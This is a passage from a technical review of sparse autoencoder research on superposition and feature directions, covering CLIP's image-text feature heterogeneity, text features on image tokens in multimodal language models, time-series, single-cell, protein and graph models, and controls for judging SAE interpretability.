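Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that the image and text versions of a concept usually have different directions. The sparsity rule is therefore not a sufficient explanation. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for latents that were active together on matching images and captions. In CLIP, SigLIP2 and two other versions of CLIP, more strongly correlated latents had more similar directions, but even at correlations above 0.8, the directions were rarely the same.

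Lee and colleagues also used COCO's object labels, because activity on matching pairs is an imperfect measure of meaning. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image latent that best distinguished photographs of the object and the text latent that best distinguished captions mentioning it. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. They call the difference between the image and text directions cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

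Some of this distance comes from error in the SAEs. When two SAEs were trained on the same modality from different random weights, latents that were active together were still an average of 0.17 apart. Image and text latents chosen in the same way were 0.56 apart. If the errors in the image and text SAEs are independent, removing them would reduce this distance only to about 0.47.

The distance also depends on which latents are included. It was about 0.27 for pairs in which both latents were in the most stable 5% of their dictionaries. The directions of these latents may be better estimated. They may also be better aligned in the model, because stable latents tend to be common, and Lee and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training aligns common features most strongly. A figure of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable average for a dictionary, but the distance varies between concepts.

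They also prove that any modality gap implies different image and text directions for at least one concept, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same features at the same strengths. This assumption is strong, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. It also excludes features that mark the modality itself, like the dimension with values of 0.5 and −0.5. Such a dimension can create a gap even if every content feature has the same direction in both modalities.

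In a joint embedding model, an image feature and a text feature are never active at once, because each embedding comes from either an image or a text. Their directions can be 61 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.489, without the serious interference that would occur if both features were active together. The overlap is useful because it makes a photograph of a dog similar to a caption about one. High coherence in a multimodal dictionary is therefore not a sign of harmful crowding among features.

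### What a shared latent costs

Suppose a concept has the direction φ in images and ψ in text, both of length 1, with ρ = φ · ψ = 0.489. The best single direction for both lies midway between them:

m = (φ + ψ) / ‖φ + ψ‖

Its overlap with either one is √((1 + ρ)/2), or about 0.863. Squaring this gives the share of the squared length that survives when m replaces φ or ψ, which is (1 + ρ)/2, or about 74%. The remaining 26% becomes reconstruction error. Two separate latents avoid the error but split the concept. A third option is to use m together with a correction, which points one way for images and the opposite way for text:

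| Code for one concept | Latents needed | Active at once | Squared length kept | Same latent in both modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One midway direction | 1 | 1 | 74% | Yes |
| One direction per modality | 2 | 1 | 100% | No |
| Midway direction plus corrections | 3 | 2 | 100% | Yes |

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active latents, so it will learn the second code if it has enough latents. Lee and colleagues prove that this code minimises the reconstruction loss when features are very sparse and the dictionary has at least two latents per concept. With fewer latents, some features have to share a latent, and the SAE groups them by angle rather than by meaning. For example, it would merge the image features for "dog" and "wolf", if their directions were 40 degrees apart, rather than the image and text features for "dog", which are 61 degrees apart.

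If the same correction worked for every concept, the third code would need only one extra latent per modality for the whole dictionary, though it looks wasteful for a single concept. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They trained an SAE on the assumption that a shared concept has the same average energy in images and text. Latents active in both modalities accounted for all of the alignment between images and text. The single-modality latents acted as fixed offsets that fully explained the modality gap, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance.

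The two studies thus disagree about how much of a concept is specific to its modality. To decide between them, researchers could subtract each text direction from its matching image direction and check whether the differences point the same way across concepts. If they do, a few shared corrections would explain most of the distances that Lee and colleagues measured.

### Training for shared latents or matching them afterwards

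Kaushik and colleagues change the SAE's training so that it prefers shared latents. For an image with latent values zᵢ and its caption with values wᵢ, they add a group-sparse penalty to the loss:

λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The penalty is 2λ if the image and caption activate different latents, each at strength 1, and 1.41λ if they activate the same one. Training also hides the same random subset of latents from the image and its caption at each step, so both must be encoded with the remaining ones. Each modality has its own learned offset, but they share all dictionary directions. The method therefore assumes that images and text differ by a constant and otherwise use the same directions.

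They tested it by zero-shot classification, in which the model assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar code. Accuracy on ImageNet was 30% with the codes of a standard TopK SAE for CLIP, 37% with those of the new SAE, and 69% with CLIP's original embeddings. The results were better for CLAP, a similar model for sound and text. With the penalty alone, accuracy at naming musical genres rose from 38% to 71%, which matched the accuracy of the original embeddings. Music and its descriptions may be easier to put into shared features than photographs and captions, but the tests also differ, as ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

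To support the approach, they prove that any completely split dictionary can be turned into one in which matching inputs share latents. But the proof allows one new dictionary entry for each pair in the data, or up to three million extra entries for a training set of three million pairs. It therefore does not show that a dictionary of practical size exists.

The penalty can also switch concepts off when directions differ. Lee and colleagues worked out the best solution for a single concept and an SAE with one active latent. For a concept of strength 1 and a distance of 0.511, a shared latent is best only when λ is between 0.66 and 1.22. Above 1.22, the best solution is to switch the concept off. Both thresholds are proportional to the concept's strength, so at λ = 0.7 a concept of strength 1 would get a shared latent, while one of strength 0.5 would be switched off. Real SAEs are more complicated,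 and Kaushik and colleagues found fewer dead latents with their penalty than without it.

The method that Lee and colleagues propose leaves the directions alone. They train separate SAEs for images and text, compute how strongly each image latent correlates with each text latent over matching pairs, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text latents so that matched latents have the same number. On CLIP, with the same total number of SAE parameters for every method, the results were:

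| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with equal-energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The equal-energy term comes from Dhimoïla and colleagues, and the group-sparse version appears here without the random masking. Matching the SAEs afterwards was clearly better for finding captions and images, and it did not increase the reconstruction error. On a larger CLIP model, however, the matched SAEs had lower ImageNet accuracy, at 36% compared with 39% for the plain shared SAE and 45% with the group-sparse penalty.

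Matching relies on two assumptions that are not quite right: that every image latent has exactly one counterpart in text, and that latents active on the same image-text pairs mean the same thing. For example, an image latent for surfboards may correlate with a text latent for waves. The method paired the expected image and text latents for only 29 of the 65 object categories, although the shared SAEs managed only 5 to 18. Retrieval also improved when the researchers replaced the one-to-one matching with a rotation that mixes latents. In a single run, the rotation ranked the correct caption first 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the matching. This result fits the many-to-many bridges that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

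A latent could also keep the same index across modalities but have a different direction in each. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to connect an image model to a language model, using one shared sparse encoder and a separate decoder for each modality. The system does well at captioning images and answering questions, but this does not show that each latent has the same meaning in both modalities.

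### Text features on image tokens

A language model is trained only to predict text, not explicitly to match image features with text features. Using its existing features for image tokens may be the easiest way to predict text.

Early evidence that models share features between text and images came from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but some latents also responded to relevant images. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge, and others responded to pictures related to brain science, transport and tourist attractions. These were selected examples, so they show that shared features exist but not how common they are. A dictionary learned from text also can't be expected to include features that occur only in images.

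In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) measured how well text features describe image tokens in each layer. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and trained only a linear map between them. Because the language model did not change, existing SAEs trained on its text activations remained valid. The combined model did about as well on several benchmarks as the first version of LLaVA, whose language model had been trained further on images.

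For the 256 image tokens in each picture, they compared three measurements with those for text:

- how large the reconstruction error was;
- what fraction of latents was active;
- whether the existing description of any of the three strongest latents matched something in the picture, according to GPT-4o.

The text SAEs needed more latents for image tokens in the early layers than in later ones, and still reconstructed them less accurately. All three measurements levelled off around layer 18 of 26. By that layer, the latents' descriptions often matched the picture.

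Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens do not fit the early layers well. This may be partly because early text features often concern spelling and word fragments, which have no counterpart in an image patch. One possible cause of the improvement in later layers is that each layer adds its output to the activations, so image tokens accumulate the language model's own representations. The SAE could reconstruct these well even if it represented the original visual information poorly. The match with the descriptions is better evidence that the latents represent what is in the picture, although only one of the three had to fit.

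CLIP is also a favourable choice because its encoder has already learned to match images with text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* also connects language models to DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learn without captions. Images encoded by these two models activated text features too, so the image encoder does not need prior training on captions.

### One dictionary for both kinds of token

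An SAE trained only on text can describe image tokens without capturing everything in them. *SAE-V* (2025) compares text-only SAEs with SAEs trained on both images and text. In all three multimodal models tested, the SAEs trained on both had lower reconstruction loss. They also worked well on ordinary language models. In one of the three, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they had more active latents than the text-only SAE, which the paper attributes to the image tokens.

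When the dictionary covers both image and text tokens, many latents respond to both. Olson and colleagues compared the 1% of latents in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active on pictures of an ImageNet class with the 1% most active on text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes they examined, a result they describe as preliminary. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters judged whether the images and texts that activated randomly chosen latents had the same meaning. Latents whose images and texts matched in meaning were more common in later layers, consistent with the results from Gemma. Single neurons showed the same trend, so it does not depend on the SAE.

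Latents in such dictionaries often respond less cleanly to images than to text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) scores latents by how similar the inputs that activate them are to one another. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, the average score is 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text. The difference may be exaggerated, because the similarity of two random texts can differ from that of two random images. But the problem is clear in some latents, such as one for a park bench that is also active on the grass around it.

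To address this, they divide each image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend strongly to one another, then add two penalties to the SAE's training. One encourages all the patches in a region to activate the same latents, and the other encourages different regions to activate different ones. In layer 15, the average overlap between a concept's region and the patches that activate its best latent rose from 0.52 to 0.59, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance.

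The penalties apply only to image tokens, yet the latents' meanings became slightly more consistent between images and text. In layer 5, the share of latents whose image and text descriptions a language model judged to agree rose by 4.3%. Unlike group-sparse training, the method does not need matching images and captions. It relies on the assumption that a concept fills a region of the image, which is reasonable for a bench but not for several features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, such as position, lighting and the outlines of objects.

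### What multimodal fine-tuning changes

Venhoff and colleagues kept the language model frozen, but most developers of models that combine images and text train it further on both, which could change its features. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied this in LLaVA-MORE, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. They further trained the original language model's SAEs on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 questions about pictures. Each latent keeps its number, so researchers can compare its direction before and after this training.

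SAEs adapted only to text tokens left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained, and those adapted only to image tokens left 3.7%. Among SAEs adapted to both, those that started from random weights left 5.0% unexplained, while those that started from the original text dictionary left 3.2%. So that dictionary is a useful starting point even when most of the tokens in a sequence are image tokens. However, very large activations may make the 0.5% figure for text misleadingly low.

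The directions changed in a similar pattern. SAEs adapted to text stayed close to the original dictionary in every layer, while those adapted to images moved far from it in the early layers but stayed close in the later ones. Image tokens therefore seem to need different directions in the early layers and to share the language model's own directions in the later ones, even when the language model is free to adapt.

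To find features that fine-tuning had changed, Naghashyar and colleagues used the SAEs adapted to text. They selected the latents that were active on visual input and whose directions had rotated most, which were about 5% of all latents. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with two more models and found that about 20% of latents qualified in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5.

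These percentages don't measure how much of the model changed. "Rotated most" means the top 25%, so the result could never exceed 25%. Both papers report that nearly half of the latents had no visual activity. If rotation had nothing to do with vision, about 13% of latents would pass both tests by chance. That matches the figure for InternVL3.5 and is more than twice the figure for LLaVA-MORE. Some of the rotation may also come from training the SAEs on a narrow set of questions rather than from changes in the language model.

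Better evidence comes from removing individual features. Batra and colleagues searched the selected latents for those that respond to spatial relations such as "above" or "left of", then removed one latent's direction at a time from the activations of the text tokens in every layer. For the features with the largest effects, accuracy on spatial questions fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by at most 1.5 points. They tested each feature on the examples that activated it most, so the drops would probably be smaller on a random sample of spatial questions.

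Because the intervention did not change the image tokens, the text tokens must have contained information about the picture that the model needed. The features also depended on the picture, since their average activity fell when the researchers changed the image but kept the text the same. A latent that is active only on text tokens can therefore represent something in the image, and sorting latents by the type of token that activates them will miss this.

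## Time series, biological data and physical simulations

Photographs, speech and web text contain a wide variety of objects, words and events, so networks trained on them have many rare features to represent. Other data can be much simpler, such as a city's electricity use, which mostly follows daily and weekly cycles. A network that forecasts it may need fewer features than it has dimensions. Superposition would then bring no benefit, and a wide dictionary should contain few useful features that a narrow one lacks.

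### A forecaster that gains nothing from a wider dictionary

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested this on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. PatchTST cuts the recent past of a series into overlapping patches of 16 time steps and treats each patch as a token. Yıldırım trained one-layer versions on eight standard datasets, including weather, road traffic and electricity use, to forecast 96 to 720 steps ahead. The layer's feed-forward part has 32 to 256 hidden values per patch, depending on the network. Yıldırım trained three SAEs on these values for each network, with half as many latents as hidden values, the same number, and four times as many.

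Yıldırım then replaced the hidden values with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the forecast error changed. If the values held many features in superposition, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest. On average, their results differed by only 0.214%.

This would mean little if the forecasts hardly depended on the hidden values, so Yıldırım also set them all to zero. On the four datasets from electrical transformers, this never raised the error by more than 8.3%, so there was little for a dictionary to preserve. Forecasting electricity use 96 steps ahead is a better test, because zeroing the values raised the error by 131%. Replacing them with the smallest dictionary's reconstructions raised it by 3.3%, and using the largest's raised it by 2.9%. So 128 latents preserved more than 97% of what 256 hidden values contributed to the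 forecast's accuracy. This is good evidence that nearly everything useful at this point in the network fits into fewer directions than there are dimensions.

In a second test, Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active latents by five. The forecasts changed by an average of 0.031, on data scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. This is much weaker evidence, because a feature can have a small or large effect whether or not it shares its dimensions with other features. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the change. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the middle layers of several leading forecasting transformers.

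The result leaves open whether PatchTST uses superposition elsewhere. The feed-forward values are twice as wide as the activations that connect the parts of the network, and those activations have as few as 16 dimensions. Superposition is least useful where a network has the most dimensions, so finding no strong superposition in the feed-forward values is weak evidence about the narrower activations. Yıldırım, however, argues that the finding is informative about the whole network because it holds even in this expanded space.

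The SAEs may also have missed features. Some had fewer than one active latent per patch on average, so a larger dictionary had little chance to separate features. Yıldırım tried weaker sparsity penalties, but reports only how many latents they activated, not how accurate the forecasts remained. The paper describes the large dictionaries as largely inactive, although at most 7% of their latents were dead on seven of the eight datasets. Average error can also hide a rare feature, such as one for public holidays, that matters for only a few forecasts.

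Still, there is independent reason to think that simple models are enough for these datasets. Yıldırım points out that linear models forecast them about as well as transformers do. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks used superposition only when they had a ReLU, so superposition probably helps a network little on a task that a linear model can handle. However, the one-layer networks do not quite match the published three-layer PatchTST in every case. Their error was up to 16% higher, and the larger network may need extra features to close that gap.

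### Forecasters trained on many kinds of series

Chronos-T5 is a much larger forecasting model, trained on series from many fields. It rounds each value to one of 4,096 levels and treats the levels as tokens, much like words. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents at six points in the largest version, which has 1,024 dimensions. It then deleted latents one at a time in three encoder layers and measured the change in an error score for probabilistic forecasts. All 392 deletions made the forecasts worse.

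Part of this apparent contrast with the PatchTST result probably comes from the SAEs. When 200 latents at the last encoder layer were deleted one at a time, each deletion raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra deleted the same latents cumulatively, the error stayed at about 3.6 throughout. Both results would make sense if most of the added error came from replacing the activations with an imperfect reconstruction, regardless of which latents were missing. Comparing each deletion with the complete reconstruction would remove this effect.

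The middle encoder layer gives better evidence that individual latents matter. Deleting a latent there raised the error by a median of 1.26 and a maximum of 38.61, a spread that a constant reconstruction error can't explain. Many latents in that layer responded to sudden jumps in a series.

The number of active latents also varied with depth. About 390 were active in an early encoder layer, fewer than the layer's 1,024 dimensions, and about 4,400 in the last layer. The early layer may not need superposition, or its SAE may have trained badly. Without dictionaries of several sizes or repeated training runs, the 4,400 active latents don't establish that the last layer has that many features.

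Sparse features can also be found in forecasting models that do not round values to tokens. MOMENT, another large time-series model, receives patches of continuous values (*Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, 2024). *TimeSAE* reports that an SAE for MOMENT explained 79% of the variance with 99.9% of its latents inactive, and that changing single latents altered the model's output predictably. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also found sparse features that follow coherent patterns over time. PatchTST differs from these models in its size, the variety of its training data, and the point where Yıldırım trained the SAEs.

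### Gene activity in single cells

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Each token represents a gene, and each cell is a list of about a thousand or more genes. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. With 32 active latents per token, the SAEs explained an average of 82% of the variance in Geneformer and 90% in scGPT.

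The dictionaries had 82,525 live latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Geneformer's latents come from 18 layers with 1,152 dimensions each, so there are about four latents per dimension within a layer, a ratio set by the dictionary size Kendiukhov chose. Kendiukhov concludes that the model compresses its features more than seventyfold, but that figure divides the latents from all 18 layers by the dimensions of one.

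Kendiukhov's other argument for "massive superposition" compares the latents with the activations' singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components. In Geneformer, 99.8% of latents matched none of the top 50 singular vectors, where a match is a cosine similarity above 0.7. But most features would also go unmatched in a network without superposition. If features are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any one vector add up to at most 1, so at most two features can match it. Fifty vectors can therefore match at most 100 features, which would leave at least 91% unmatched in a layer with 1,152 perpendicular features.

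Singular vectors also mix features that vary together. If ten perpendicular features have equal variance and are all equally correlated with one another, the leading singular vector points midway between them and has a cosine of 0.32 with each. A latent that matches no singular vector is therefore not one of the main axes of variation, but this has little to do with whether features outnumber dimensions. Directions that recur across training runs, like those in CLIP and HuBERT, would be better evidence.

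The latents contain biological information. Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that most activated each latent overlapped with known gene groups in five databases more than chance would predict. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's latents and 29% to 34% of scGPT's matched at least one group. Geneformer's match rate was highest in the first two layers, so much of this information may come from what the model has learned about each gene by itself, before it takes the rest of the cell into account.

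We can learn much less from the latents about which genes control others. Kendiukhov used cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time, including 48 genes for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer latent in 92 of 100 cases. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors had responding latents that matched the genes they are known to control. With SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues, the number was 5, and none of the original 3 was among them, so even these few matches may be due to chance.

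Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but little about how they affect one another. This is plausible, though the database of known targets is incomplete and each test used only 20 altered cells. Either way, the result doesn't show how the model arranges its features, since a network can have thousands of features in superposition without any of them describing causes.

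### Proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models learn to predict these much as text models predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,420 latents on each layer of a small version of ESM-2, which has 320 neurons per layer. They compared latents and neurons with 433 properties from a protein database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. In the best layers, 2,548 latents matched a property, compared with 46 neurons, and the latents covered 143 different properties, compared with 15 for the neurons.

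As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained SAEs on the shuffled model. No latents matched the database properties, although hundreds still matched single amino acids. The biological features therefore come from what the model learned, while latents for individual tokens can appear without any learning. Such latents could also mislead researchers who study text models.

Simon and Zou take the difference between latents and neurons as a sign that ESM-2 represents most concepts in superposition. But concepts can fail to line up with neurons without any superposition, as Shi and colleagues stress. The comparison also favoured the latents, which outnumbered the neurons 33 to 1. The 143 properties could all have perpendicular directions in 320 dimensions, so they could fit without superposition. The 2,548 matching latents could be evidence of more than 143 features only if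 the several latents for one property stand for different features. Some do seem to differ, such as three that respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in a family of enzymes.

Protein families may provide the many rare features that superposition requires, since there are thousands of families and each protein belongs to only a few. Gujral and colleagues found that their latents most often encoded protein family and certain functions, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) found both family-specific and general features in ESM-2.

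Latents that match a biological label can still be unreliable. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a latent associated with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a test of prophage detection, examined this latent on new genomes. The latent activated cleanly on the viral regions of some genomes but gave noisy or unrelated signals in others.

### Fluids and graphs

Walrus is a transformer that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. Its SAE features did not match physicists' standard decompositions of a flow. This is weak evidence against the features being meaningful, because many standard decompositions use perpendicular components, such as waves or principal components, and there is no reason to expect a sparse dictionary to reproduce them. Olshausen and Field's edge detectors did not match the principal components of photographs either.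 But without known physical features to compare with, it is hard to tell an unfamiliar feature from an SAE error.

Graph networks process objects joined by links, such as atoms in a molecule, and update each object's activations using those of its neighbours. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained small graph networks on artificial graphs with known features. As they widened the last hidden layer in a task with 16 classes, overlap between feature directions fell, rose near 16 dimensions, and then fell again. The researchers suggest that around this width the network uses extra dimensions to form new features before it spreads the existing ones apart.

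Another task required the networks to detect loops of three, four, five and six objects. Sixteen dimensions are more than enough for four features, but 44% to 88% of the networks, depending on the architecture, gave at least two of the features almost the same direction or exactly opposite ones. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how these networks pass information along links, which makes detectors for loops of similar length reuse the same signals. Overlap can therefore come from a network's architecture, even when the network has enough dimensions to keep its features separate.

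### What best predicts the differences

Discrete tokens are an obvious candidate, because the models closest to text in this respect, such as ESM-2, gave some of the richest dictionaries. The comparison between PatchTST and the other sequence models is confounded, however:

| Model | Input | Training | Main SAE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Continuous patches | Forecasting, one dataset at a time | A wider dictionary hardly helped |
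| Chronos-T5 | Values rounded to tokens | Forecasting, many kinds of series | Some latents strongly affect forecasts |
| MOMENT | Continuous patches | Rebuilding hidden patches | Changing latents has predictable effects |
| Geneformer | Genes ranked by activity | About 30 million cells | 45–59% of latents match gene groups |
| scGPT | Genes with continuous values | About 33 million cells | 29–34% match gene groups |
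| ESM-2 | Amino acids | Predicting amino acids | Up to 2,548 latents match 143 properties |

The difference between Geneformer and scGPT is not clear evidence in favour of discrete inputs, because both models receive the identity of each gene as a token. They also differ in width and depth, and Kendiukhov trained their SAEs on different cells.

Evidence from other domains counts more strongly against this explanation and suggests that discrete tokens are neither necessary nor sufficient for superposition. Image models take continuous pixel values, yet CLIP has thousands of directions that recur between training runs. The small transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained to sort or reverse sequences used discrete tokens but showed no sign of superposition.

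The training task does not explain the pattern well either, since PatchTST and Chronos are both trained to forecast. The details of the task may still matter. PatchTST is trained to minimise average squared error, and representing something that rarely affects the forecast does little to reduce that error.

The best-fitting explanation is the number of independent factors in the data relative to the network's width. Sorting a short sequence or continuing a daily cycle involves few factors, while proteins and photographs involve very many, most of them rare. Yıldırım similarly expects medical recordings such as EEG to require richer representations than the standard forecasting datasets. But nobody has measured the number of factors separately from the networks, so it is easy to call a dataset simple after finding that a wide dictionary did not help.

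There are also very few results to explain. PatchTST is the only clear negative result among these models, and none of the positive results shows a single decoder recovering more features than there are dimensions. A direct test would be to train networks of the same size on a single dataset and on a mixture of many, with separate runs for continuous patches and rounded tokens. If the number of factors matters rather than the input format, wider dictionaries should help with networks trained on the mixture in either format, but not with those trained on the single dataset.

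## Whether interpretability tools work equally well across modalities

Most comparisons between networks so far have used SAEs to find features. But an SAE can do well on the usual tests without finding them, so a good score is weak evidence until we compare it with the score of a dictionary that could not have learned the features.

### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds that training can only partly change:

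- *Frozen decoder.* The dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- *Frozen encoder.* The weighted sums that determine when a latent fires stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The SAEs had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, and were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions:

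| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where chance is 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language, and the score averages the model's success on both.

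The paper concludes that such tests cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. Its best evidence is the soft-frozen decoder, but that decoder's directions are less random than they sound. A direction with the minimum similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, this second similarity could still be as high as 0.31. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned partial versions of real features.

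The fully frozen versions are stricter controls. They did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, but only slightly worse on detection. Across all the models and layers tested, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

Some of the editing comparisons could hardly have shown a difference between frozen and fully trained SAEs. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. This is probably because half the score measures whether other facts stay unchanged, and an edit with no effect changes none of them.

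The researchers also asked a language model to describe latents and then predict from each description which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were 90% accurate for a fully trained SAE and 88% for a soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%. The frozen-encoder comparison is the most relevant to labelling, because a description is about when a latent fires, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn that. Training does seem to make latents easier to describe.

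People can also find meaning in directions that have no special role. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by their activation along a neuron or a random direction in BERT, an early language model. Two annotators looked for a pattern in either the top ten sentences or a random sample, without knowing which they were seeing. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random samples (14%).

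The patterns often differed between collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction will often be alike. The same should be true of any network that groups similar images or sounds.

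### Controls for images and sound

The apparent meaning of a latent in an image model can change in the same way. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched DINOv2 for a latent that represents Brazil. They found one that responded to their pictures of the country, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

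One measure of whether a latent has a single meaning is the monosemanticity score of Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. For a given latent, it is

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums run over pairs of different images, aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is how similar another image model finds the two images. In each CLIP layer tested, the best neuron scored only 0.01, whereas the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.

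Sparsity alone could produce much of this gap. After scaling, a neuron has a positive value on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all pairs. A latent active on only two images gets their similarity as its score, so two near-identical photographs give it a score close to 1. Pach and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, and the answers agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. The score therefore reflects what people see as similar, but random latents might score well too.

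In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that on CLIP, the average monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single latents, not for averages over a whole SAE.

Two tests of their own did separate trained SAEs from both controls. The first finds up to three latents that together match an attribute that people have labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. The second uses pairs of pictures in which an image generator has changed one attribute, for example from a solid belly to a striped one. The latents matched to "striped" should switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the average changes in the two sets, counting +1 for switching on and −1 for switching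 off, the score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

A perfect set of latents would score 2. The untrained SAE and the random activations scored close to 0. This test is a stronger control than top-ranked images because only one attribute is meant to change.

The audio evidence is weaker. Aparin and colleagues compared the latents that best separate accents with latents chosen at random from the same trained SAE. This tests their ranking method, but not whether training the SAE mattered. A comparison with an SAE whose encoder is frozen, using HuBERT or Whisper, would test that directly.

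### Labelling latents automatically

A dictionary with thousands of latents is of little use without labels. The standard method is to show a language model the inputs that activate a latent most and ask what they have in common. This works less well for images than for text, because a photograph contains many things besides the one that activated the latent.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, label latents without any example images. They use models that combine an image encoder with a language model:

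1. They give the encoder a blank white image.
2. At a middle layer, they add a multiple of one latent's dictionary direction to the activations of every image token.
3. They ask the language model to describe what is highlighted in the image.

To test a label, they had an image generator draw pictures from it. The score is the probability that such a picture activates the latent more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. For 1,000 latents in Gemma 3's image encoder, the results were:

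| Source of the label | Score | Average activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.69 | 0.353 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.74 | 0.365 |
| Top images plus steering | 0.81 | 0.518 |
| Steering along a random direction | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Steering along another latent's direction | 0.45 | 0.008 |

Steering alone was slightly worse than using top images, but combining them was better than either. The last two rows show that the labels depend on the direction added. They don't show whether random directions also produce sensible-sounding descriptions, as Bolukbasi's annotators might expect. The largest version of Gemma 3 described the white image as a stylised bird in flight even without steering, so a fluent description is not enough to show that it reflects the added direction.

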